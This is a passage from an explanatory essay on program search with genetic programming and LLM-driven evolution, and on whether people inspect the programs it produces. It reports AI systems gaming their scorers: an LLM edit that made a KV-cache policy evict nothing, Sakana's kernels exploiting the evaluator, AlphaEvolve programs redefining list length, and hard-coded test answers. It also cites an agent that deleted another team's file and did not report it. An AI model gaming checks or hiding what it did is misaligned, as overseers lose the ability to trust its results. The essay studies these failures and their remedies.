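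The 304 implausible patches passed because of how the tests ran. For libtiff, a library for reading image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal that nothing went wrong. They did not check the image, so 137 bad patches passed. For PHP, the test script was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the language. A patch could break the script meant to test it, and the evaluator counted some crashes as passes.

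The plausible patches had a different problem, which a made-up example shows. Suppose a program should reject images larger than 1,000 units, but someone typed the wrong limit:

```
if size > 100:
    reject(image)
```

The failing test supplies an image of size 500, which the program should accept. Changing 100 to 1000 fixes the fault. Deleting both lines also passes the test, and the two patches get the same score unless another test supplies an image that is too large. Several of the real patches were like the second one. One removed a check in libtiff, which reopened a known security hole that could let a remote attacker run code. Others disabled ordinary features, such as gzip's ability to decompress non-empty files.

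Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg.

Qi and colleagues eventually found the faults in these patches by reading them. The patches were short and public, and for each wrong one they could write a test that it failed. But this came three years after the 2012 paper, and by then several other papers had analysed the patches or the methods behind them without systematically checking whether the patches were correct. For one of those papers, programmers worked with some of the patched code. They maintained it as accurately as code with human-written patches, and with less effort. There is no sign that any of them noticed that the patches were wrong. Code with a missing feature is easy to read, and it looks fine to someone who doesn't know the feature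 should be there.

### What the wiring diagram left out

An inspector of source code at least has the whole artifact in view, which is not true of evolved hardware. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson evolved circuits on a reconfigurable chip, whose cells can be wired together in different ways, to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, he had a circuit that did this perfectly. According to Lehman and colleagues, it worked only at the temperatures found in the laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that particular chip. When Thompson disabled the cells that had no connection to the main circuit, the circuit performed worse. Those cells could not have mattered according to the wiring diagram, but they were apparently affecting the others through some subtle electromagnetic coupling.

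In a multiplexer tree, cutting off a branch that is always multiplied by zero is safe, because the language defines what each gate does and allows no other influence. Symbolic programs have this advantage over physical circuits only if the language has no influences the reader doesn't know about. For example, some of the GenProg patches removed code that gave a variable its starting value. The program then used whatever was already in memory, so it might pass the tests on one machine and fail on another.

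A reader also needs to understand the system that runs the code. Babak Hodjat once evolved a multiplexer with fewer rules than the task seemed to require. He and his colleagues assumed it was a hack, but a test of every possible case quickly showed that it was correct. They then read the code carefully to learn why, and found that it relied partly on the order in which the software evaluated the rules.

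### A cache that never shrank

The search keeps whatever code scores best, sensible or not, even when a language model writes the changes instead of a random process. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually complete record of how such a search went wrong.

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores intermediate results for every token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model's weights. An eviction policy decides which tokens to drop from the cache. Poudel and colleagues searched for policies written as short Python programs. A language model proposed edits to the programs. The evaluator then ran a second model with the reduced cache and scored each policy by how well that model did on part of RULER, a benchmark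 about finding information in long texts.

Each policy gave every token a score and then had to return the positions of the k best. The starting program did this in one line:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]
```

Say the scores are 5, 1, 9 and 2, and k is 2. The function `argpartition` rearranges the positions, counted from zero, so that the best two come last, for example as 1, 3, 0, 2. The slice `[-k:]` then keeps only the last two, which are positions 0 and 2. In two of four runs, the language model at some point dropped the slice:

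```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)
```

This returns all four positions. The surrounding code kept every token on the list it received and never checked the list's length against the memory budget. The policy therefore evicted nothing, the second model had its entire cache, and the score went up.

Both runs ended with a policy that scored 95.6 on the full benchmark while supposedly discarding 88% of the cache, compared with 95.7 when nothing is discarded. Poudel and colleagues found this suspiciously close, checked which tokens the two policies kept, and found that both kept every token. They then looked in the code for the reason. With the slice restored, the policies scored 68.2 and 27.0. The best policy in the study scored 84.6, and a good hand-designed one scored 69.2.

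The same thing happened in a longer run. This time the function that selected the tokens was outside the part of the file that comments marked as editable, but the search software's standard prompt never mentioned the markers, and nothing blocked edits outside them. At step 1,073 the search had found a legitimate policy that scored 90.7. By step 1,264 an edit to the function had removed the same slice, and the search kept the resulting program, which scored 95.6, but not the legitimate policy.

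The hack consists of five missing characters. A Python programmer who checked whether that line returns k items would probably know within a minute. But a run goes through hundreds of programs, and Poudel and colleagues used the score to choose which ones to inspect. A hack that kept half the tokens might have scored well without standing out as much.

Something similar happened more publicly at Sakana AI, a Japanese company. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used LLM-driven evolution to speed up kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic on graphics chips. It claimed gains of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Within days, outsiders tried the kernels and couldn't reproduce the gains. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company said the system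 "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. In the longer extract in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanks the readers who tested its kernels, says the system could find other exploits too, and apologises. By then it had made the evaluator more robust. Publishing the code helped a great deal, though people started by running it rather than reading it.

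Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving code, have run into similar cheating. How often AI agents cheat seems to depend heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The tracker also counts misbehaviour other than fooling a scorer. In one example, an agent that had to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and did not report it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also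 reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations.

These agents were carrying out single tasks. Hacks are a bigger risk in a search, because it makes many attempts and keeps the ones with the highest scores. If each of 500 edits had an independent 0.8% chance of being a hack, the chance of at least one hack would be 98%. Even if the model rarely produces hacks, a single one with a high enough score can still take over the population.

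### Better tests and hidden tests

The obvious remedy is to fix the evaluator, and Qi and colleagues tried this with GenProg. They repaired the test scripts, added a test to expose each wrong patch, and ran the searches again. GenProg produced 13 new patches for two defects, all of them wrong. When they added a test for each of those defects and reran the search, GenProg produced no patches.

That is an improvement, since no patch is better than one that reopens a security hole, but it doesn't repair any software. GenProg may have been unable to build the right patches. Its search space contained correct patches for only three of the 20 defects that a later system's search space could repair correctly. The score also did little to guide the search. Most of the defects had one failing test, so the unpatched program was already one point short of perfect and a half-finished repair didn't raise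 the score, much as in the parity problem. Better tests can help when the search can reach a good program. *How Different Is It Between Machine-Generated and Developer-Provided Patches?* (2019) summarises a study of GenProg and a similar system on 998 bugs, in which tests that covered more of the program led to better patches.

The cache policies needed a rule rather than more examples. The evaluator now rejects any policy that returns the wrong number of tokens, repeats one, or returns a position that doesn't exist, and it treats a violation as invalid output instead of a low score. This closes the gap for every input because it checks the property itself. But someone has to think of the property first, and Poudel and colleagues added the strict version after they saw from the hack what was missing.

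Another common remedy is to hold some tests back. A program that has only memorised the visible tests should fail the hidden ones. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured how well this works. They gave coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 154 hard programming problems and held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. The remaining tests were in folders where the agents could read and edit them.

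On the 145 problems with sound tests, nine submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Two had the test answers written into the code. Three were what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions, which work on many inputs without solving the problem, for instance by computing small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The other four were real attempts to solve the problem that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three more heuristic solutions passed every test, including the hidden ones, because the hidden tests came from the same collection as the visible ones, which covered the range of inputs poorly.

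Hidden tests would not have caught the cache hack. The evaluator used only a fraction of RULER during the search, so most of the full benchmark was in effect a hidden test, and the policies that evicted nothing scored 95.6 on it. They gave good answers on new texts but didn't save memory, which no number of further questions about the texts would have revealed. Similarly, more simulated landings would not have exposed Feldt's overflow as long as the same simulator did the scoring.

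EvilGenie also has nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers or break the problem's own rules. On these, the agents wrote test answers into a third of their submissions, compared with about 1% on problems with sound tests. Some of the faulty tests were almost impossible to pass any other way.

### A second model that reads every candidate

A language model can read every program in a long search, which a person can't do. Gabor and colleagues asked seven models to judge the 308 submissions from the OpenAI and Anthropic agents and compared the verdicts with those of human reviewers. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors, and GPT-5 made one, flagging a legitimate program with an adjustable parameter as a hack. These three models did much better than the hidden tests, which suggests that reading code exposes hacks when the reader is looking for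 them and has the problem statement.

This evidence is thin. There were only 12 true cases, the programs were answers to self-contained puzzles, and the human reviewers mostly looked at submissions that a model or an automatic check had already flagged. A hack that fooled all of them would probably have been recorded as honest. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) responds to the concern that human inspectors and model judges can both be unreliable. It plants known loopholes in its tasks so that software can detect for certain when an agent uses one. This is a good way to measure cheating, but it can't find loopholes that nobody planted.

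*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes a search system called Vesper. A coding agent writes each candidate program, an evaluator scores it, and a second agent reads the code to decide whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. The search doesn't build new candidates from programs that fail this review. The task was to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that their radii add up to as much as possible. The best total by a human was 2.634.

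When GPT-5.2-Codex, a strong model, wrote the programs without a reviewer, some scores exceeded ten billion. When the reviewer was switched on, it rejected 7.8% of that model's candidates in one setting and 16.6% in another, but none from the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models hack more and that the need for detection grows with capability. This conclusion is based on only two models, and other results suggest the opposite. In Gray Swan's tests, the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat least, and Gabor and colleagues found that the more capable of Anthropic's reasoning models cheated less.

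The reviewer also probably did not improve the search. For the runs without one, Ishibashi and colleagues threw out every score above 3 before picking the best. The best remaining total was 2.63599, the same as the best with a reviewer. With the smaller model, the runs with a reviewer did worse because reviewing used tokens that could have gone to generating more candidates.

The cut-off at 3 works because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's area of 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, which gives at most √(26/π), or about 2.88, so any higher score must be a hack. A lower score could also be a hack, but a computer can check a packing completely by comparing the 325 pairs of circles for overlaps and each circle with the four sides, provided that the agent can't alter the checker. This takes almost no time and doesn't require reading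 the program that produced the packing. A reviewer is more useful on tasks where nobody knows how to write such a check.

Agents may copy a hack even after it has been rejected, if they can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that shared a record of one another's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. Vesper has an optional shared record where agents can look up earlier attempts. The 16.6% rejection rate comes from runs with the record on, and the rate was 7.8% with it off. There were only two runs of each, so the difference could be chance. Vesper is designed to add only candidates that pass review to the record, but other agents could have copied any hack the reviewer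 missed.

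## AlphaEvolve in mathematics: do experts read the programs?

Mathematics should be a good field for reading evolved programs. A computer can often fully check a mathematical object, such as a packing of 26 circles, and this rules out many hacks. Mathematicians also tend to care why a construction works, so they have a reason to read the code. Google DeepMind has tried LLM-driven evolution on open problems with two systems, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve.

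### How AlphaEvolve works

The kissing problem asks how many unit spheres can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains that a user of AlphaEvolve supplies a problem statement in ordinary language, an initial program and an evaluation function. The initial program is usually a naive solution, such as one that places two spheres on each axis. The evaluation function, which AlphaEvolve cannot modify, runs a candidate program and scores the result. For the kissing problem, it would check that every centre is at distance 2 from the central one and that no two centres are closer than 2, and then count the spheres.

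AlphaEvolve keeps an archive of programs with their scores. In each round it picks some of the better ones and puts them in a prompt, together with the problem statement and any advice from the user. A language model replies with an edit to the code. AlphaEvolve applies the edit, the evaluator scores the new program, and the program joins the archive, where later rounds may pick it. The user sees the best score so far and the program that achieved it.

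In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. A computer can check the arrangement by comparing all 175,528 pairs of centres, so nobody has to read the program that produced it.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. They mostly used "search mode", in which each evolved program is itself a search procedure that gets the best object found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on it. One slow call to a language model can then start a search through millions of objects using little compute. The final object often comes from a chain of specialised programs, each improving on the previous one's output, so the last program alone doesn't show how the object was found.

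### What the cap set programs taught

The best case for reading evolved code comes from the older system, FunSearch. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (*Nature*, 2023), Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to the cap set problem. The problem concerns lists of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2. Lists are added digit by digit, dropping multiples of 3, so 2 + 1 gives 0. A *cap set* is a collection of these lists in which no three different ones add up to all zeros. With two digits, 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set, but including 02 would break it because 00 + 01 + 02 = 00. The problem is to find the largest cap set for each n, and mathematicians know the exact answer only up to n = 6.

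FunSearch did not evolve a whole program. The researchers wrote a fixed skeleton, which works roughly like this:

```
cap = []
for v in all lists, highest priority first:
    if v and two members of cap never add up to zero:
        add v to cap
```

FunSearch evolved only the function that gives each list its priority. If that function gives every list the same priority and the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, then with two digits the skeleton picks 00, 01, 10 and 11, which is the best possible. With eight digits, it picks the 256 lists that contain no 2. The previous record was 496, and FunSearch found a priority function that gives 512.

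The skeleton also protects against hacks. A bad priority function makes the cap set small, but the skeleton never adds a list that breaks the rule.

The researchers read the winning function and noticed that a list's priority depended on whether the same digit appeared at matching positions from the two ends, such as second and second to last. They used these reflections to simplify the program by hand into an explicit description of the 512 lists. Keynote slides by Romera Paredes quote the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, a co-author, as saying that "this idea of classifying by number of reflections is novel".

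Reading the programs helped even more with a related problem. An *admissible set* is a recipe for combining small cap sets into large ones. Its members are again lists of 0s, 1s and 2s, all with the same number of non-zero digits. Any three members must differ in a prescribed way in at least one position. A full set has one member for every choice of the non-zero positions, so with 12 positions and 7 non-zero digits it has 792 members.

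FunSearch found a full set of this size. Its code treated the positions in four groups of three (0, 4 and 8; 1, 5 and 9; and so on). This suggested a symmetry, and when the researchers checked the set, they found that rotating the digits within any group turns every member into another member. For example, if a member has 0, 1, 2 in positions 0, 4 and 8, there is another with 2, 0, 1 there and the same digits elsewhere. One member therefore determines up to 3⁴ = 81 members.

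They then told FunSearch to look only for sets with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer choices. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* compares the two searches on a larger case, with 15 positions and 10 non-zero digits. The unrestricted search never found a full set, while the restricted one succeeded in two of five runs. Larger symmetric sets raised the best lower bound on how fast cap sets grow per added digit from 2.218 to about 2.220. That was the largest improvement in 20 years, though the upper bound is still 2.756.

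This meets a fairly demanding standard of inspection, because the readers formed a hypothesis from the code, tested it on the output, and used it to find something the search had missed. Program search may also have made the object easier to understand. Fewer than 1% of full sets with 12 positions have the symmetry, but all three that FunSearch found have it. A short program has little room to treat every position differently, so it tends to produce regular objects. Georgiev and colleagues suggest more generally that searching over programs favours simple structures, much as Solomonoff induction favours short descriptions.

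But FunSearch's setup kept its programs readable. It evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines and favoured shorter programs when choosing which to include in the next prompt. It also needed around a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512. AlphaEvolve is more capable and needs only thousands of samples, but it can evolve a whole file with hundreds of lines, which gives a reader much more to get through.

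### Readable on request

AlphaEvolve can still produce readable results when the task demands a general rule, which Georgiev and colleagues call generalizer mode. They used it to search for small Kakeya sets, which are sets that contain a line in every direction. The points come from a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at p. The evaluator scored each program on many large primes, so a stored list of good points for one prime would have been little use for the others.

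In three dimensions, one of the resulting constructions works for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, and has at most (2p³ + 7p² − 1)/8 points. For p = 13, that is at most 697 of the 2,197 points in the grid. Georgiev and colleagues could write the set as a formula. They gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that the construction works and derived its size. Another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a form a computer can check.

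Harder cases needed more human work. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it themselves. For the related Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve built surfaces too complicated for Deep Think to analyse easily. The researchers simplified the approach by hand and found a better construction than AlphaEvolve's.

To get programs that people could interpret, they also showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small cases. In search mode they did not ask for readability, and they say the evolved programs are not easy to interpret. The mathematical objects these programs find can still be informative. One inspired a further paper by Terence Tao, a coauthor.

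A better number without an explanation may be less useful to mathematicians than a slightly worse one with an explanation. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) compares AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres with two earlier papers that had reached 592, one by studying geometric symmetries and the other by extending a general optimization method. Davis, a computer scientist who disclaims expertise in the area, thought both papers looked more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

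### What eleven mathematicians looked at

Bäuerle and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how outside mathematicians use AlphaEvolve. Eleven faculty members and senior researchers had access for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments on problems they chose. Some were proficient in Python and others rarely wrote code. Bäuerle's team interviewed them, logged their experiments and collected the messages they exchanged with the development team.

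A single experiment can run for days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. The mathematicians mostly judged a run without reading these programs. They checked soon after launch that the experiment was still running, then came back daily or every few days to look at the score chart. A series of tiny gains might be rounding error or luck, while a jump could mean a new strategy. Besides the chart, they relied most on the constructions, such as a set of points or a matrix, and on pictures of them.

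AlphaEvolve's interface also showed short summaries of the programs, written by a language model. Bäuerle and colleagues describe these summaries as vague, but they helped users decide which programs to examine more closely. Some users wanted to understand the ideas in the code. One wanted to understand the idea behind a branch of the search that had produced many good programs.

This is good evidence about what experts do with long programs, though the interface encouraged that behavior. Its designers had decided beforehand that code was often a poor way to judge an experiment, and they built the display so that users didn't need to read the code. Nobody tested whether the mathematicians could have understood the programs if they had tried.

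It was often reasonable not to read the programs. If a program outputs 593 spheres and an independent check confirms that they fit, the program can be thrown away. But the result then depends on the evaluator, so a mathematician who skips the thousand-line program still has to make sure that the much shorter evaluator measures the right thing. In this study, a language model usually drafted the evaluator too, and it also wrote the code that drew the pictures. One participant was glad not to have to write any code, while another found that asking the assistant to change one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluation code.

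### The list that changed its length

It often didn't. Bäuerle and colleagues report that hacks were a frequent way for experiments to fail. One user described a program that defined its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length". In Python, such a hack takes three lines:

```
class LongList(list):
    def __len__(self):
        return 1000000
```

Suppose a program returns two spheres in a list of this type. The evaluator loops over the list and finds two spheres that touch the central one and don't overlap. If it then counts them with Python's `len` function, the score is a million. AlphaEvolve couldn't change the evaluator's code, but the program returned an object that changed what `len` did. Requiring the program to write its answer to a file as plain numbers would prevent this.

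Georgiev and colleagues observed the same "cheating phenomenon". One cause was evaluators that checked a condition at only some of the infinitely many points where it had to hold. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the evaluator tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function −sin²(10πx) passes because it is exactly 0 at all eleven points, but it falls to −1 halfway between them. The trick is easy to spot in a formula this short, but it would be much harder to see in a function stored as hundreds of numbers.

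The AlphaEvolve team added an assistant that checks each experiment for known weaknesses before it starts. Users found it helpful, but new hacks still appeared during runs. One user said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users typically ran a short experiment, watched what went wrong, tightened the evaluator and started again.

### What evolves in a run

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) examines what such programs contain. Its data set, EvoTrace, records 121 runs of 100 iterations each, with 10,672 programs in total. Four openly available systems similar to AlphaEvolve produced the programs, using five language models. Six of the tasks are mathematical and ten come from programming contests.

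In mathematics, the best program at the end of a run typically had 1.33 times as many lines and 1.70 times as many numeric constants as the starting program. Contest programs hardly grew, but they were already long at the start.

This growth is modest next to classical bloat, which took one of Langdon's trees to a million nodes. But that run produced about 2.7 million candidates, while an EvoTrace run produces around a hundred, most of which don't contribute to the winning program. In mathematics, the typical winner is only six edits from the starting program, so growth by a third is roughly 5% per edit. By comparison, Langdon's typical tree grew by about 9% in the hundred generations after generation 400, or less than 0.1% per generation.

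The two kinds of growth may have different causes. Langdon's trees had long since stopped improving, whereas a naive starting program can be expected to get longer as it improves. Padding also protected the trees from random cuts, but a language model chooses where to edit. Pelleriti and colleagues counted lines without measuring how many affect the output, so we can't say how much of the new code is neutral. We also can't tell whether the growth would continue, but if it compounded at the same rate, a program would be 17 times its original length after 1,000 iterations.

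In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the language model added had been deleted earlier in the same line of descent, usually about five iterations before. For example, one program searched for good arrangements by making random changes and gradually accepting fewer bad ones, at a speed set by a cooling rate. An edit changed the rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. A few iterations later, another edit restored the old line, including its comment. The line then disappeared and came back again. In the paper's main text, the 30% figure counts only exact copies, but in the appendix it also includes lines that match apart from their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. The true share of restored code may therefore be lower.

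The most common kind of edit was tuning a number. To see how much this contributed, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and used a standard optimizer to adjust up to eight constants in each, without changing the programs' structure. With 24 trials per program, the optimizer matched or beat the final result of the whole run in 13 of 15 cases. On one geometry problem, the evolutionary run had ended at 0.521, and tuning an earlier program gave 0.886.

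This partly helps readers, because someone who understands the structure of a program from halfway through a run may already understand most of what matters about the final one. But the numbers are hard to interpret. A reader can't tell from the code why a cooling rate should be 0.99992, and the only reason may be that it scored well, much as with a weight in a neural network.

Pelleriti and colleagues also repeated the prompts behind 36 breakthroughs, ten times each. The language model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached about three quarters of the original score. So a strange feature of the winning program may have little to do with its high score.

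### Is the evolution necessary?

Much of this clutter comes from editing programs again and again. An alternative is to ask a language model for many separate programs and keep the best. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared this method with ShinkaEvolve, an open system that works much like AlphaEvolve, on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The budget was $20 per problem. Separate sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. A second simple method, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, did so on six.

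Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run because the runs are expensive, so luck could explain some of these results. AlphaEvolve itself, probably with a much larger budget, did far better on the eleven-dimensional kissing problem, reaching 593 spheres compared with 438 for both simple methods.

The problem setup, which is the part of an experiment that people write and can most easily read, made more difference than the search method. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve and the three other methods had all improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions. With this change, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a further gain about twenty times as large.

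Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, with 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five tasks. Each step of evolution used about six times as many tokens as a separate sample because its prompt contained earlier programs. When both methods had the same number of tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings of system and task. It won by 23 to 28% in the other three, which all involved the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle between them is as large as possible.

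These margins may understate what evolution can do, since its scores were still rising when the comparison ended, while those from sampling had nearly levelled off. One of the original results, however, was far too high because a scheduling program had scored five times the baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions. Oved and colleagues confirmed the hack by rerunning the programs and counting the transactions. After they removed such programs, evolution's lead on that task was 2 to 4%.

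### Making a run easier to follow

Better tools might get more people to examine the programs in a run. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, first showed eight engineers and researchers a ShinkaEvolve run with 50 programs in its standard interface. All eight could read code well, but they could not tell from the code and scores what strategy each program used. One said of the information on screen that "none of it helps me understand". A co-author who had long used the system routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was.

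EvoMaestro displays the run as a family tree with the best programs marked. It groups programs by the reasoning the language model gave for its edits, and a chat assistant explains the code and attaches notes to particular lines. Users can also suggest a change, merge two programs or stop one from becoming a parent.

In a demonstration, the same co-author used it for about 16 hours over a week on a network-routing problem. A summary of the run raised the question of whether the best programs used all their time, and the recorded running times showed that they took at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed. The co-author suggested that the programs search until just before the limit, which raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and then merged in an idea from another program to reach 45,000. The co-author needed some understanding of the programs to do this, but the decisive clue came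 from their running times rather than their code.

Twelve people then tried both interfaces. On a seven-point scale, they rated EvoMaestro 6.20 on average for how well it helped them understand the run, against 4.65 for the standard interface, and they reported less mental effort with EvoMaestro. They rated the chat assistant's code explanations highest.

These ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and a wrong explanation, like ChatGPT's account of the factory scheduling rule, can feel as clear as a correct one. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss such errors, especially outside their own field. They also tested the interface on small runs, with 50 programs for the twelve participants and about 200 by the end of the demonstration, while an AlphaEvolve experiment can produce tens of thousands.

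## Short rules in use: a data-centre scheduler and learned controllers

Short, readable programs should be most useful for tasks like scheduling jobs or steering a machine. A program doing this work keeps making decisions on inputs that nobody has checked in advance, so the people who run it have to trust the program itself. A mathematician, by contrast, can discard an evolved program once its output has passed a check.

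### A scoring rule in Google's data centres

Google's data centres run under a system called Borg, which assigns incoming jobs to machines. Each job needs some processing power (CPU) and some memory. If a machine runs out of memory while half its processors are idle, no further job fits, and the idle processors are *stranded*. Borg therefore needs a good rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, print the rule that an early version of AlphaEvolve found:

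```
def alpha_evolve_score(required, free):
    cpu_residual = required.cpu / free.cpu
    mem_residual = required.mem / free.mem
    return -1.0 * (cpu_residual + mem_residual +
                   mem_residual / cpu_residual +
                   cpu_residual / mem_residual)
```

The first line lists the inputs, which are what the job requires and what the machine has free. The next two lines calculate what share of the machine's free CPU and free memory the job would take. The name "residual" is misleading because it suggests what is left over. The last statement adds the two shares and the ratio of each to the other, then negates the total. Borg favours the machine with the highest score, though it also considers other objectives.

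Say a job needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory, and three machines have room:

| Free on the machine | CPU share | Memory share | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | −3.0 |
| 20 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.1 | 0.5 | −5.8 |
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.5 |

The machine with 20 free CPUs scores worst. Two jobs like this one would use all its memory and leave 16 CPUs idle. The two ratios add up to 2 when the shares are equal and more when they differ, so the rule favours machines whose free resources come in the same proportions as the job's needs. The shares also favour emptier machines, so the third machine beats the first. They can add at most 2 to the total, so a large enough mismatch always outweighs them.

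A programmer can learn all of this from the code in a few minutes, and can also see what else to check. For example, the function would divide by zero on a job that requested memory but no CPU, so the surrounding code has to exclude such jobs. The programmer can't learn from the code how much capacity the rule saves, because that depends on the mix of jobs and machines.

The search started from the rule already used by Borg, Google's cluster scheduler, and the evaluator was a simulator fed with historical snapshots of Google's workloads. In Google's measurements, the new rule also beat the old one on recent workloads not used in the search. Google then deployed it across all its data centres, where the company measured that it recovers on average 0.7% of its computing resources. The rule had been in production for over a year by May 2025, according to the company's announcement that month,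 Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). Google had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, but chose the evolved rule because it performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

All of this evidence comes from Google. Novikov and colleagues give neither the old rule nor any scores for the reinforcement-learning alternative, so outsiders can't judge how strong either was. When AlphaEvolve became generally available in 2026, InfoQ (2026) pointed out that every performance figure in the announcement came from Google or its customers. Still, Google had a strong financial reason to measure this correctly, and it kept using the rule.

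The rule's place in the system also limits the harm it can do. Borg applies it only after finding the machines that can run the job. A bad score could waste capacity, but it couldn't put a job on a machine without room for it. Google used a similar arrangement for another evolved rule, which decides how to cut a large matrix multiplication into blocks. The choice of blocks affects how fast the multiplication runs but not what it computes. The evolved rule increased the speed by 23% on average.

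AlphaEvolve also edited some low-level code directly, where a bad edit could make the code give wrong answers. During the search, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with the original's on random inputs. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. They had a clear specification to check against, since the new code only had to give the same answers as the old.

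### Copying a neural network into a tree

The Borg rule scores one placement at a time, whereas a controller for a robot or a game makes a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. In reinforcement learning, such a controller is called a *policy*. It takes the current state, such as the positions of a ball and a paddle, and returns an action. Most policies today are neural networks. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) say that the lack of rigorous guarantees is still a major barrier to using these policies, and that larger and more expressive policies have made the problem worse.

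Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, train a neural policy first and then copy it into a decision tree, which is a program made of nested if-statements. Each internal node compares one number, such as the ball's speed, with a threshold, and each leaf names an action. Their algorithm, VIPER, works as follows:

1. The neural network plays several games, and VIPER records every state along with the network's action.
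2. VIPER fits a decision tree to the records.
3. The tree plays several games. For every state it reaches, the network supplies the action it would have taken, and VIPER adds these to the records.
4. VIPER fits a new tree to all the records and goes back to step 3. After a set number of rounds, it returns the best tree.

The third step is needed because the tree's mistakes lead it into situations that the network would have avoided and so never demonstrated.

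Some mistakes also matter much more than others. In an example from Bastani and colleagues, the best policy walks left along a row of squares and steps down at one square to collect a prize. A policy that always walks left agrees with it everywhere except at that square but gets nothing, while one that always walks right disagrees almost everywhere but finds a prize nearly as large at the other end. A method that counts disagreements would choose the policy that always walks left.

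VIPER therefore gives each state a weight equal to the total future reward the network expects from that state minus what it would expect after the worst possible action. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the right move might be worth 20 points and the wrong one 0, for a weight of 20. If the ball is flying away, the values might be 20 and 19.5, for a weight of 0.5. When VIPER samples from its records to fit a tree, it draws the first state forty times as often as the second.

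The trees vary enormously in size:

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
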